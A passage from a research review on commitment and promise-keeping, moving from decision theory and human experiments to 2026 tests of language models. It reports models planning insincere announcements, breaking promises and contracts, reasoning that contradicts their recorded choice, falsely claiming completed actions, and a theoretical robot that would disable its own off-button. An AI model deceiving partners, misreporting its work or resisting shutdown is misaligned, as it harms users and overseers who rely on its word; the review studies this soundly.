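summed over all the goals the person might have. The robot does not try to work out which goal the person actually has.

Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons and a person might want tea or coffee from it. Whichever drink they want, they have a 50 per cent chance of getting it, so their power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1. If the robot commits to a drink for each button and labels the buttons, their power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1. The robot therefore makes the commitment if it considers the person rational enough to use the labels.

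In this model, the robot commits by removing actions from its later options, and the state includes the commitments it has made. People in the model choose as if the robot will do the worst thing it has not ruled out, so ruling out actions can only improve the outcome they expect. Heitzig and Potham say they made this assumption to give the robot a reason to commit, not because it is realistic. Their result is therefore better evidence about how to build a robot that makes commitments than about what such a robot would do if people were less suspicious.

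Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove a related result for a less pessimistic person, who is perfectly rational and thinks the robot might take any action it has not ruled out. If the person's goals do not concern whether the robot commits itself, and the robot always takes the action it considers best, then it is at least as good for the robot to commit itself as to remain free, and usually better. The robot commits to the policy it would have considered best anyway, so it only has to let people know what to expect, whereas the agent in the rescue has to commit itself to something it will later want to avoid.

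The 2026 paper also considers a robot that can commit to obeying an order once the person has confirmed it a set number of times. More confirmations catch more mistaken orders, but they delay the result and make it more likely that the person will mistakenly fail to confirm a correct one. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time and values a result 1 per cent less for each step it is delayed, the best rule is to ask for one confirmation. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is then about 0.96, compared with 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately. The commitment is useful because the robot otherwise has a reason to keep asking, since an irreversible action ends the person's power to change their mind.

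These results about commitments are purely theoretical. The 2025 paper reports an experiment in a simulated grid, but the task required no promises. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way. The 2026 analysis also finds that such a robot would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. People might therefore be able to rely on the robot's promises but be unable to get rid of it.

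## Experiments on how people keep commitments when payoffs are known

Heitzig and Potham's robot commits itself only when its overall aim gives it a reason to, but people often commit themselves without being asked, even in simple tasks where it does them no good. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, studied this with a computer game. Players used the arrow keys to steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants. They were told to reach one in as few steps as possible, with a bonus for doing so, and the instructions did not mention intentions or commitment.

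The researchers ran a reward-maximising program on the same maps. It gained 30 points for reaching a restaurant and lost a thirtieth of a point for each move. Its choices depended only on the figure's current position, not on where the figure had been heading, so it was a re-optimising agent. It also made occasional random errors, at a rate taken from earlier models of human behaviour.

### A push off course

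The fifty students in the first experiment knew that about one move in ten would go wrong and push the figure into a neighbouring square. In the first nine rounds, these pushes were random. In the tenth, when the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the game pushed the figure the opposite way. If both restaurants had been six steps away, the one the player was heading for was now seven steps away and the other five.

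Thirty-five of the 50 players still went to the original restaurant, which took them two extra steps. The program never did in 50 runs. No player reported noticing anything unusual about the last push.

A few of the random pushes in the earlier rounds had effects similar to those of the planned push. When a push left the two restaurants equally far away, players kept to the original one in 30 of 41 cases, and the program did so in 26 of 52. When a push left the original restaurant further away, players kept to it in 12 of 14 cases and the program in none of 10. These samples are small, but they make it less likely that the result depends on something peculiar to the planned push.

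### Closing off a goal

In the second experiment, 20 people played 289 rounds on maps with barriers. Most maps had a crossroads where one path led to only one restaurant and the other led to both. Taking the path to only one restaurant was a form of self-binding, because it made changing course later harder.

Players took the closed path 65 per cent of the time when they reached the crossroads after two steps, about 86 per cent after four, and 80 per cent after six. They showed no clear preference when the crossroads came at the start or after one step. The program showed no preference at any distance. The experiment ended with another planned push, which left both restaurants equally far away. After this push, 19 of the 20 players kept to their original choice, compared with 11 of 20 runs of the program.

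Cheng and colleagues then ran a preregistered version online. Thirty-one people took the closed path 64 per cent of the time when the crossroads came after four steps, but only 34 per cent when it came at the start. For another 30 people, the researchers kept the same barriers but moved the restaurants slightly, so that both paths stayed open. Neither preference appeared, so players had not simply been reacting to the layout of the barriers. People seem to keep their options open until they have made up their minds, and then prefer to close them.

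### What the open path is worth

Cheng and colleagues treat the two paths as equally good, which would make self-binding harmless. But random pushes still occurred in these rounds, with a one-in-15 chance at each step, and a player who can still reach either restaurant may be able to take advantage of a push.

Suppose one of the seven possible pushes moves the figure a step away from the restaurant it is heading for and a step closer to the other. If both restaurants were equally near before the push, switching saves two steps. On the closed path, the other restaurant is too far away for switching to help, so the open path saves an average of 1/15 × 1/7 × 2, or about 0.02 steps, for each step on which both restaurants remain equally near. Over five such steps, it would save about a tenth of a step.

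The program's calculations included the pushes, so its choices give some idea of how much of an advantage the open path gave. With ten steps to go, an advantage of a tenth of a step would have led the program to take the open path about 58 per cent of the time. It showed no clear preference, so the advantage on the actual maps was probably smaller. Self-binding may therefore have slowed the players slightly, but not enough to affect their bonuses much. If it did slow them, their preference for the closed path would be harder to explain as a way of getting there faster.

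The open path is also worth less to someone who won't switch goals. Nearly all the players in the second experiment kept their original goal after the last push, so they would rarely have taken advantage of a lucky push on the open path. A sophisticated agent that foresees it won't switch loses nothing by closing off the other goal.

### Choosing the next goal early

Another 20 people played a game like Pac-Man, with two dots on the board and no random pushes. A new dot appeared whenever the figure ate one. When the old dot and the new one were equally far away, players went for the old one about 57 per cent of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for the new one. Players still chose the old dot in 17 per cent of rounds when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4 per cent when it was the one five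 steps further away.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that players had already settled on their next dot while heading for the current one. The preference for the old dot is much weaker than the one for the closed path. The old dot had also been on the screen longer, so players had more time to work out how to reach it. They could therefore have planned ahead without any resistance to changing the plan.

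### The effect of company

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the first experiment in four settings, with 50 people in each. The table shows what happened after the planned push.

| Setting | Kept to the original goal | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% | 1.24 |
| Beside an artificial player they believed was a person | 88% | 1.88 |
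| Beside another person | 92% | 2.48 |
| Alone in the game, with someone else in the room | 86% | 1.88 |

The other person in the last setting sat behind the player and read a book. The researchers introduced this person as an assistant who could help with computer problems. People seem to persist more in company, even when nobody is watching their moves.

It is uncertain how much more persistent people are when someone sits behind them, because people who play alone vary in how persistent they are. *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, an earlier conference paper by the same group (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues), also reports a figure of 86 per cent for people with someone sitting behind them. But its figure for people alone is 70 per cent, and the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.054).

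In the shared games, the researchers told players that going to the same place as the other player would not affect either of them. Players still ended up at a different place from the other player in 70 per cent of rounds with the artificial player and 66 per cent with another person. When the artificial player showed its choice first, people usually went elsewhere. When people showed their own choice first, they nearly always kept to it, though this happened in only 29 rounds. When both showed at the same moment that they had picked the same place, people kept to their choice 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent when one side had moved first.

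This habit of giving way to whoever visibly commits first could prevent many of the clashes in Kokotajlo's commitment races, as long as each side sees the other's move in time. Although the habit rewards moving first, people took longer to reveal their choices in the shared games than when they played alone. But the players were not competing, and they might hurry if only one of them could have the goal.

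### Goals chosen before the work begins

*Because I want to* (Chu and Schulz, 2022) used a task that needed almost no planning. Adults chose whom to help, such as hungry kittens or lost ones, and then learned that their choice would take more work than the alternative, such as 20 mouse clicks instead of 5. They could then switch. Over four choices, they did the harder task 2.89 times on average, compared with 1.14 times for people who saw the options and the work together.

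In a second experiment, people made two choices of the same kind and two in which they heard that the animals they had chosen no longer needed help. On average, they kept to the harder task in 1.41 of the two ordinary choices and 0.85 of the other two. Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal becomes valuable as soon as people adopt it, because they can use it to decide what to think about and what to do next.

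Liking could explain much of the difference in the first experiment. For people who chose before learning about the work, the extra work always went with the option they liked better. For people who saw everything at once, it did so only half the time. Suppose that liking outweighs the extra work in a share x of choices, and that the work decides the rest. People who see everything at once then take the harder task in x/2 of their choices, and people who choose first take it in x. People who saw everything at once took the harder task 1.14 times out of 4, so x is 57 per cent, and people who chose first should have taken it about 2.28 times. They took it 2.89 times, which leaves a difference of about 0.6 that commitment could explain. This objection is weaker for the navigation experiments, because the restaurants were interchangeable.

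Chu and Schulz also tested children aged four to six, who copied simple or complicated drawings. The results followed the same pattern as the adults', although the researchers were still collecting data. Committing to a later goal in advance seems to develop more slowly. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied 50 children aged five and six, and only the six-year-olds committed in advance. Children who were better at preparing their attention also tended to commit more, with a correlation of 0.40. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that keeping to a plan both saves effort and requires it.

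Working with someone else seems to strengthen commitment at an even younger age. Kanngiesser et al. (2017) cite earlier studies in which preschoolers were more committed to finishing a task when they were doing it with a partner, even if they had made no agreement and even if the partner was absent.

### Promises between strangers

Keeping the commitment depends on having made a promise to another person. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) examines a game with a similar structure. Player A can stay out, in which case each player gets $5, or let player B decide. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, an average of $10. By backward induction, B takes the $14, so A should stay out.

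When the players could not communicate, 44 per cent of the B players chose to roll, so going in was worth $4.40 to A on average, less than staying out. When B could first send A a written message, 67 per cent rolled, and going in was worth $6.70. Many of the messages contained promises. These promises were unenforceable and did not change the payoffs, but B players kept them often enough to make trusting B worthwhile.

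Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing others. Suppose B feels guilt worth g dollars for every dollar by which A gets less than A expected. If A believes that B will roll with probability t, A expects $10t. B rolls if the guilt from not rolling, 10gt, is greater than the $4 that B gives up by rolling. On this account, a promise works by raising t. As the theory predicts, B players who rolled tended to think that A expected them to.

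Another possibility is that people simply dislike breaking their word. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Pairs of people exchanged messages before they knew which of them would decide whether to roll. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the partner did not know about the switch. A decider could therefore face someone who expected a roll because of someone else's promise.

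Nearly three quarters of people rolled when they had made the promise themselves, compared with a little over half when someone else had made it to their new partner. The new partner's expectations were just as high, so the switch should have made no difference if people kept promises only to avoid guilt about disappointing others. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, apart from what others expect. Expectations may still matter, but his experiment shows that they cannot explain the effect of promises in this game.

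In the rescue, an agent that feels guilt pays the driver his 100 only if gt is greater than 1. If g is 2, it pays a driver who is more than 50 per cent confident of payment, but not one who expects nothing. It could also avoid paying by lowering the driver's expectations during the ride. An agent that dislikes breaking its word more than it dislikes losing 100 pays in every case, as Schwarz's proposal for a causal agent requires. For a designer who wants reliable promises, this dislike of breaking one's word is the better motive to copy.

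Software that exactly copied how people keep promises could run into trouble, because people felt much less bound by a promise that someone else had made to their partner. If a separate program handled the agent's payments, it would have to treat the agent's promise as binding, just as if it had made the promise itself.

### Commitment devices outside the laboratory

In Strotz's theory, only people who foresee their own changes of mind will accept restrictions on their later choices. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They offered customers a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the customer reached a date or amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, so its only advantage was the restriction.

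About 28 per cent of the people offered the account opened one. After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among those offered it than in a comparison group. Women whose survey answers showed more patience about distant choices than immediate ones were more likely to open an account, as Strotz's theory predicts.

Smokers were less willing to bind themselves. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered them an account in which they could deposit money for six months and would lose it if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11 per cent accepted. Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they accepted, had a pass rate about 3 percentage points higher than a comparison group. If that gain came mainly from the few who signed up, the benefit to them was substantial, but most smokers got nothing from the offer.

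A commitment device can also leave people worse off. Anett John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied savers who chose their own deposit schedule and the penalty for missing it. Savings rose on average, but 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. The defaulters knew that they might not keep to the plan but misjudged how large a penalty they needed, so they were neither naive nor sophisticated in Strotz's sense.

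Strotz's agent can make the same mistake. It needs a deposit of more than 1 to make it wait for the 10. If it deposits only 0.5, it will take the 6 tomorrow and lose the deposit, because 5.5 is still more than 5. By today's preferences this is worth 2.75, less than the 3 it would get with no deposit. An agent that knows all its payoffs and its own decision rule can calculate the right deposit in advance. People also face unexpected bills and changes of income, so some of the defaults may have been reasonable decisions.

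### Which explanations apply to an artificial agent

The best evidence that people persist to save effort comes from the conference paper by Cheng and colleagues. When the game froze for two or five seconds after each push, 30 per cent of players kept to the original goal, compared with 70 per cent with no pause. There were only 20 players for each length of pause. The pause may have worked by interrupting the rhythm of their key presses as well as by giving them time to think.

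Saving effort cannot fully explain why people persisted. Some did so even when they had five seconds to compare two short routes. In the online experiment, people at the start preferred the open path, although it left them with two goals to think about instead of one. The program in these experiments would have saved no effort by ignoring a push, because it had already worked out the best move from every square.

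Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that persistence also protects decisions from interference and keeps people motivated when rewards are distant. Protection from interference could help an agent that makes random errors, since each new comparison is another chance to make a mistake. An agent with steady preferences and fully known payoffs doesn't need the added motivation, because it already gives the distant reward its full weight.

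Cheng and colleagues develop predictability more fully than any other explanation. They used another program to guess where each figure was going from its moves so far. On maps where the crossroads came after six steps, this program identified the players' goals sooner than those of the reward-maximising program. The researchers propose that people have learned to act, even when alone, as if someone were trying to read their intentions, but acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to test this.

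This reason applies to an artificial agent only when others forecast its behaviour, as the driver does. But more than half of the people who played alone still persisted, which makes their persistence more informative to others than if they had persisted only in company. If a designer made an agent keep its word only when someone could check, a driver who knew this would have to work out whether anyone could check in town.

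Guilt gives an artificial agent a reason to keep a promise only if its designer builds in something that works like guilt, such as a penalty for leaving the driver unpaid. A language model might also learn a similar tendency from human writing, but the only way to find out would be to test what it does after making a promise.

The sunk-cost error is continuing with something because of the money or effort already spent on it, even though that cannot be recovered. It is often used to explain why investors put more money into failing projects, but it fits these experiments poorly. Chu and Schulz's participants had done no work when they decided whether to switch. In the first navigation experiment, players had made only one move that favoured their chosen restaurant, and the push had undone it.

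One result leaves some room for an explanation based on past effort. The odds that players would persist rose by about 22 per cent for each step they took before revealing their choice. Cheng and colleagues think that longer deliberation produces firmer commitment, but these players had also walked further. However, those steps had brought them equally close to both restaurants, so even someone who cared about past effort had no clear reason to favour one.

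For an artificial agent, past spending is no reason to continue. Progress matters when it leaves less to do, but the payoffs of the remaining options already reflect that. In the rescue, the sunk-cost error would not even lead the agent to keep its commitment, because only the driver has spent anything by the time the agent reaches town.

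## Tests of language models that promise and then choose

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the human habit of keeping promises that no longer benefit the person who made them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, in six games with three to five players. The rules stated every payoff. Each model read the action it had supposedly announced and the actions the other players had announced, then chose its action in private.

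On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size.

### Splitting the bill

In one of the games, diners agree to split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. With five diners, switching from cheap to expensive gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and raises their share of the bill by 6/5 = 1.2, so they gain 3.8 whatever the others order. The other four pay 4.8 more in total, so the group loses 1.

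| The model orders | The other four order cheap | The other four order expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 3 | −1.8 |
| Expensive | 6.8 | 2 |

GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish in all ten scenarios with five diners, including the five where it had announced the cheap one. Llama-3.3-70B ordered the cheap dish in nine of the ten, including all five where it had announced the expensive one. Llama therefore departed from its announcements six times and GPT-5 five times, but five of Llama's departures saved the other diners money.

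Breaking a promise sometimes helps everyone. In another game, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. Suppose a model announces that it will catch two fish, and the other players announce four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches only one, everyone keeps their catch, so nobody would want to hold the model to its announcement.

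Shi and colleagues therefore sort departures from promises by whom they benefit. The models took 72.9 per cent of their chances to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4 per cent of their chances to gain at its expense. This may reflect some reluctance to exploit others, though not in every model. GPT-5 took every chance to gain at the group's expense in the dinner game and in a game about contributing to a common fund.

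### Agents that ignore what they announced

A departure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an agent that ignored its announcement would depart. The researchers tested each possible announcement equally often, so such an agent would depart half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options. The average over all six games is 66.7 per cent.

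GPT-5-mini departed from its announcement in 66.7 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5 in 63.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 68.2 per cent. These models seem to have given their announcements almost no weight, which is how a re-optimising agent treats an earlier plan.

Qwen3-30B kept its promises much more often, but this may be because it calculated badly. In one game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. A player who has announced 5 when someone else is contributing only 2 can cut their effort to 2 and gain 6 without hurting anyone. Qwen3-30B passed up such gains in about 80 per cent of the scenarios in that game.

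The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the test cannot show how models treat promises they make themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned announcement would probably also break its own. But in Vanberg's experiment, people kept their own promises more often than promises someone else had made to their partner, and models may have learned the same distinction.

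The prompt also gave each model the goal of maximising its final payout. A model that kept a promise that lowered its payout would have disobeyed that instruction, so the results are weak evidence of what models do when nobody has told them what to value. A model also could not gain anything from being trustworthy, because the other players' announcements were already fixed.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the written reasoning behind 20,428 departures and rate whether the models noticed that they were breaking their word. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement, with the share ranging from 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini. This is weak evidence that the models were unaware, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, some companies filter the reasoning that users can see, and the ratings come from a single model. In one published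 example, the model concludes in its written reasoning that it should keep its promise and catch no fish, but its recorded choice is to catch five.

### Promises that models make themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let models make their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. After seeing the results, it rated how much it trusted each of the other players. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

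Each model's honesty varied widely from game to game. When all five players were copies of Claude, they never broke an announcement in the game about effort, but they broke 61.9 per cent of their announcements in a game where somebody has to volunteer for an unpleasant job. Llama's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. A single honesty score would therefore be of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

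In the dinner game, too, models that broke their announcements at similar rates behaved differently. Groups of GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements and all ended up ordering expensive dishes, for a payoff of 2 each. Groups of Llama broke 98.4 per cent, but by announcing expensive dishes and ordering cheap ones, which earned them 2.99 each. Groups of Claude all broke their word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did so in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds.

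In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the models had already written the departure into their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time. Unlike the naive agent in the toxin puzzle, these models were insincere, because they planned to say one thing and do another. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5 per cent of its departures. It mostly changed its plan after hearing what the others said.

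A reader of the private plans could therefore have predicted most of the departures in those conditions. But the setup may have encouraged models to plan them. In the prompt, the researchers asked separately what the model intended to do and what it would say, told it to maximise its outcome, and assured it that nobody else would see the plan. They then showed the model its plan again just before the final choice, which may have made it more likely to follow through. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's choice.

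### When models read promises differently

In mixed groups, a model that relied on the others' insincere announcements earned less than they did. One Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 0.82 and the others 2.37. If the majority always ordered expensive dishes, these figures imply that Llama ordered a cheap one in about half the rounds with Claude and just under a third of the rounds with GPT-5.2. Llama kept earning less through all ten rounds, even though it could see what had happened in each.

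Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT-5.2 became honest but did not become cooperative. At first they announced cheap dishes about 90 per cent of the time and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they were announcing expensive dishes and ordering them. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2. In the rescue, an agent that learned honesty in this way would truthfully tell the driver that it did not intend to pay, and the driver would still leave it in the desert.

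Repetition can make keeping a promise worthwhile, but only if breaking it affects what happens next. Suppose the agent needs the same ride repeatedly, and the driver will never stop for it again after one unpaid ride. If each ride is worth δ times as much to the agent as the one before, paying every time is worth 900/(1 − δ) in total. Leaving without paying is worth 1,000 once and nothing afterwards. Paying is therefore at least as good when δ is 0.1 or more.

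Repetition is much less effective at sustaining commitments if the agent meets a different partner each time and the partners don't tell each other how it behaved. *CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde and colleagues, compared mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language models. Shi and colleagues report its finding that the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorates when the other players vary. However, *CoopEval* measured whether models cooperated, not whether they kept promises.

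### Contracts that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on promises that take longer to carry out. In a simulation called ContractSim, a customer and a caterer agree on prices, deliveries and payments over eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer delivers in even weeks. Nothing enforces the contract, and the two sides cannot renegotiate it. The models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were prompted to maximise their own utility.

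To study how well models kept contracts, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made ones and paired them with a program that kept its side for as long as the model did. The models breached first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, as a customer, had the highest rate. It typically accepted all the deliveries and then withheld the last payment. The table compares the models as caterers with the contract-keeping program in the same role.

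| Caterer | Games in which it breached first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| Contract-keeping program | 2.8% | 49.0 |

Breaching contracts did not guarantee a higher profit, since Gemini earned less than the program that kept its contracts whenever it could. The program's few breaches came from bad luck with supplies.

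Many payoffs in ContractSim are uncertain because ingredient prices vary, food spoils and some orders arrive incomplete. A caterer may therefore breach because it has run out of money or planned badly. But when the customer's last payment is due, all the deliveries have arrived, so the customer knows exactly how much it saves by not paying and that nothing will follow. The customer is then in the same position as the stranded agent when it reaches town. The results for this payment therefore apply best to agents that know all their payoffs.

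Difficulty does not seem to explain the other breaches either. In settings with random events, models breached about as often when a careful caterer could fulfil the contract 95 per cent of the time as when it could do so only 55 per cent. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 per cent of caterers'. In one example, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

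Uncertainty caused more problems when the models negotiated their own contracts. When nothing was random, they reached agreements close to the best possible. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models included optional clauses for what would happen after a shortfall only when the researchers prompted them to consider it. These clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

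### What an instruction changes

The researchers then added a sentence telling the models not to breach first and to plan ahead to avoid having to. In another version, they told the models that the game was repeated and that a breach might lose them future contracts. Breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. When the researchers combined the two instructions, customers' payoffs fell towards those of the contract-keeping program, and caterers earned substantially less than the program.

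So these models can keep most of their contracts when asked to, and their usual behaviour partly reflects the instruction to maximise utility. If an agent told to keep its contracts paid the driver in the rescue 87 per cent of the time, at the unreliable end of that range, he would expect 87 − 40 = 47 from stopping, so he would stop if he knew about the instruction. But the agent's operator would gain by showing him the instruction and deleting it after the ride, so the driver would need some assurance that it would still be in place when they reached town.

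The models were much better at protecting themselves than at keeping their word. When their partner never paid or delivered anything, they stopped keeping their own side of the agreement in at least 89.5 per cent of the games where they had the chance. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop and lost 19.6 on average before it did, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing in that role.

### When resolute agents keep contracts

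Sajja and colleagues also prove that a resolute agent, which carries out the plan it judged best at the outset, should keep a contract under three conditions:

- Both sides do better if they both keep the contract than if they make no deal.
- The other side would do worse by being exploited than by making no deal.
- The other side knows the agent's plan before deciding whether to accept.

In the proof, the agent can plan either to keep the contract or to exploit the other side. The other side foresees a gain and accepts if the agent plans to keep the contract, but foresees a loss and refuses if the agent plans to exploit it. The agent therefore does best by planning to keep the contract, and because it is resolute, it does so even though a breach would now give it a higher payoff.

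The rescue meets all three conditions if the driver can read the agent's plan, so a resolute agent plans to pay 100 and does so.

The result depends on the agent having only those two plans. Suppose it can also plan to pay only 50. The ride costs the driver 40, so he would still make 10 and would stop even though he foresaw the breach. The agent would get 950 instead of 900. The driver would stop for any planned payment above 40, and a payment of 41 would leave the agent with 959. A resolute agent would therefore plan from the start to break its promise to pay 100. The driver could prevent this by committing to refuse anyone who plans to underpay, but then both sides would again have a reason to commit first.

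Sajja and colleagues prove a second theorem for cases in which either side might cheat. They recommend keeping the contract as long as the other side does, and withdrawing once the other side breaches. This deters cheating only if withdrawal would hurt the cheater enough. For example, it would not deter a customer from withholding the last payment after the caterer has delivered everything.

A caterer who expected such a breach would refuse the contract only if the expected loss exceeded the profit. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 22 more than the contract-keeping program. A caterer that kept its contracts made an average profit of 49 from a customer that did the same. If the caterer's loss is about equal to the customer's gain, the caterer would still make around 27, so it would accept the contract. The theorem therefore does not rule out the kind of breach that GPT-5.6 Sol typically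 committed. Sajja and colleagues conclude that preventing smaller breaches may require outside incentives.

### Programs that other models can read

The theorem also requires the other side to know the agent's plan. A model could reveal its plan by writing a short program to act for it, if other models can understand the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can understand such programs, using 239 that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

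The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted the programs' behaviour correctly about 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still correct 84 per cent of the time, so it was not just recognising well-known strategies by name. Reasoning step by step helped weaker models a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original programs from 40 to 80 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

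A driver as accurate as o4-mini would be well above the roughly 53 per cent accuracy that the rescue requires. But the test programs were not designed to mislead a reader, and an agent hoping for a free ride might well try to mislead the driver.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write their own programs to play program games. Each pair played ten matches in a row, and after every match the agents saw each other's programs and could rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, in which taking a coin of the opponent's colour adds 1 to the taker's payoff and subtracts 2 from the opponent's.

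The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive mostly wrote defences into their programs, and they did most of the direct imitation of opponents' moves. These results suggest that readable programs give some protection against deception. However, all the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, so each read code written by another copy of itself. Deception by an unfamiliar or more capable opponent might be harder to detect.

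### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Even an agent that intends to keep a promise may have no means of doing so. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry out, which they call empty. For example, a chatbot may offer to remind a user about something tomorrow, even though it will not run again until the user writes to it. In other cases, the agent lacks the necessary tool, or the action depends on someone it cannot instruct. Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can tell that such a promise is empty as soon as the agent makes it.

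The researchers gave models 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder, call back or remember an allergy. Four small open models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) had no tools and no information about what they could do between messages. They made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent of responses and falsely claimed to have done something in another 8.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often, in 4.4 per cent of responses, mostly because it said plainly that it could not help.

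GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own. Two people checked a sample of the small models' responses and found that GPT-6.1 Sol had flagged too many as failures. After allowing for all such errors, but not for any failures it missed, Tang and colleagues put the small models' failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more. Nobody had given these models a reason to cheat, so temptation does not explain their failures.

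Some promises failed even though the agent had the right tool. When the small models could schedule tasks, they still didn't use the scheduler for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The table shows, in percentage points, how each changed the small models' failure rate and how much more often models with a scheduler refused requests they could have carried out.

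| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting prevented the most failures with the fewest needless refusals, but it did so by taking out the promise and did not set up the missing reminder. In the rescue, rewriting would stop the agent from promising money it had no way of sending, but the driver would still drive on. If the agent has access to its account, then before the ride it can schedule a transfer that it cannot cancel later, which would serve much the same purpose as escrow.
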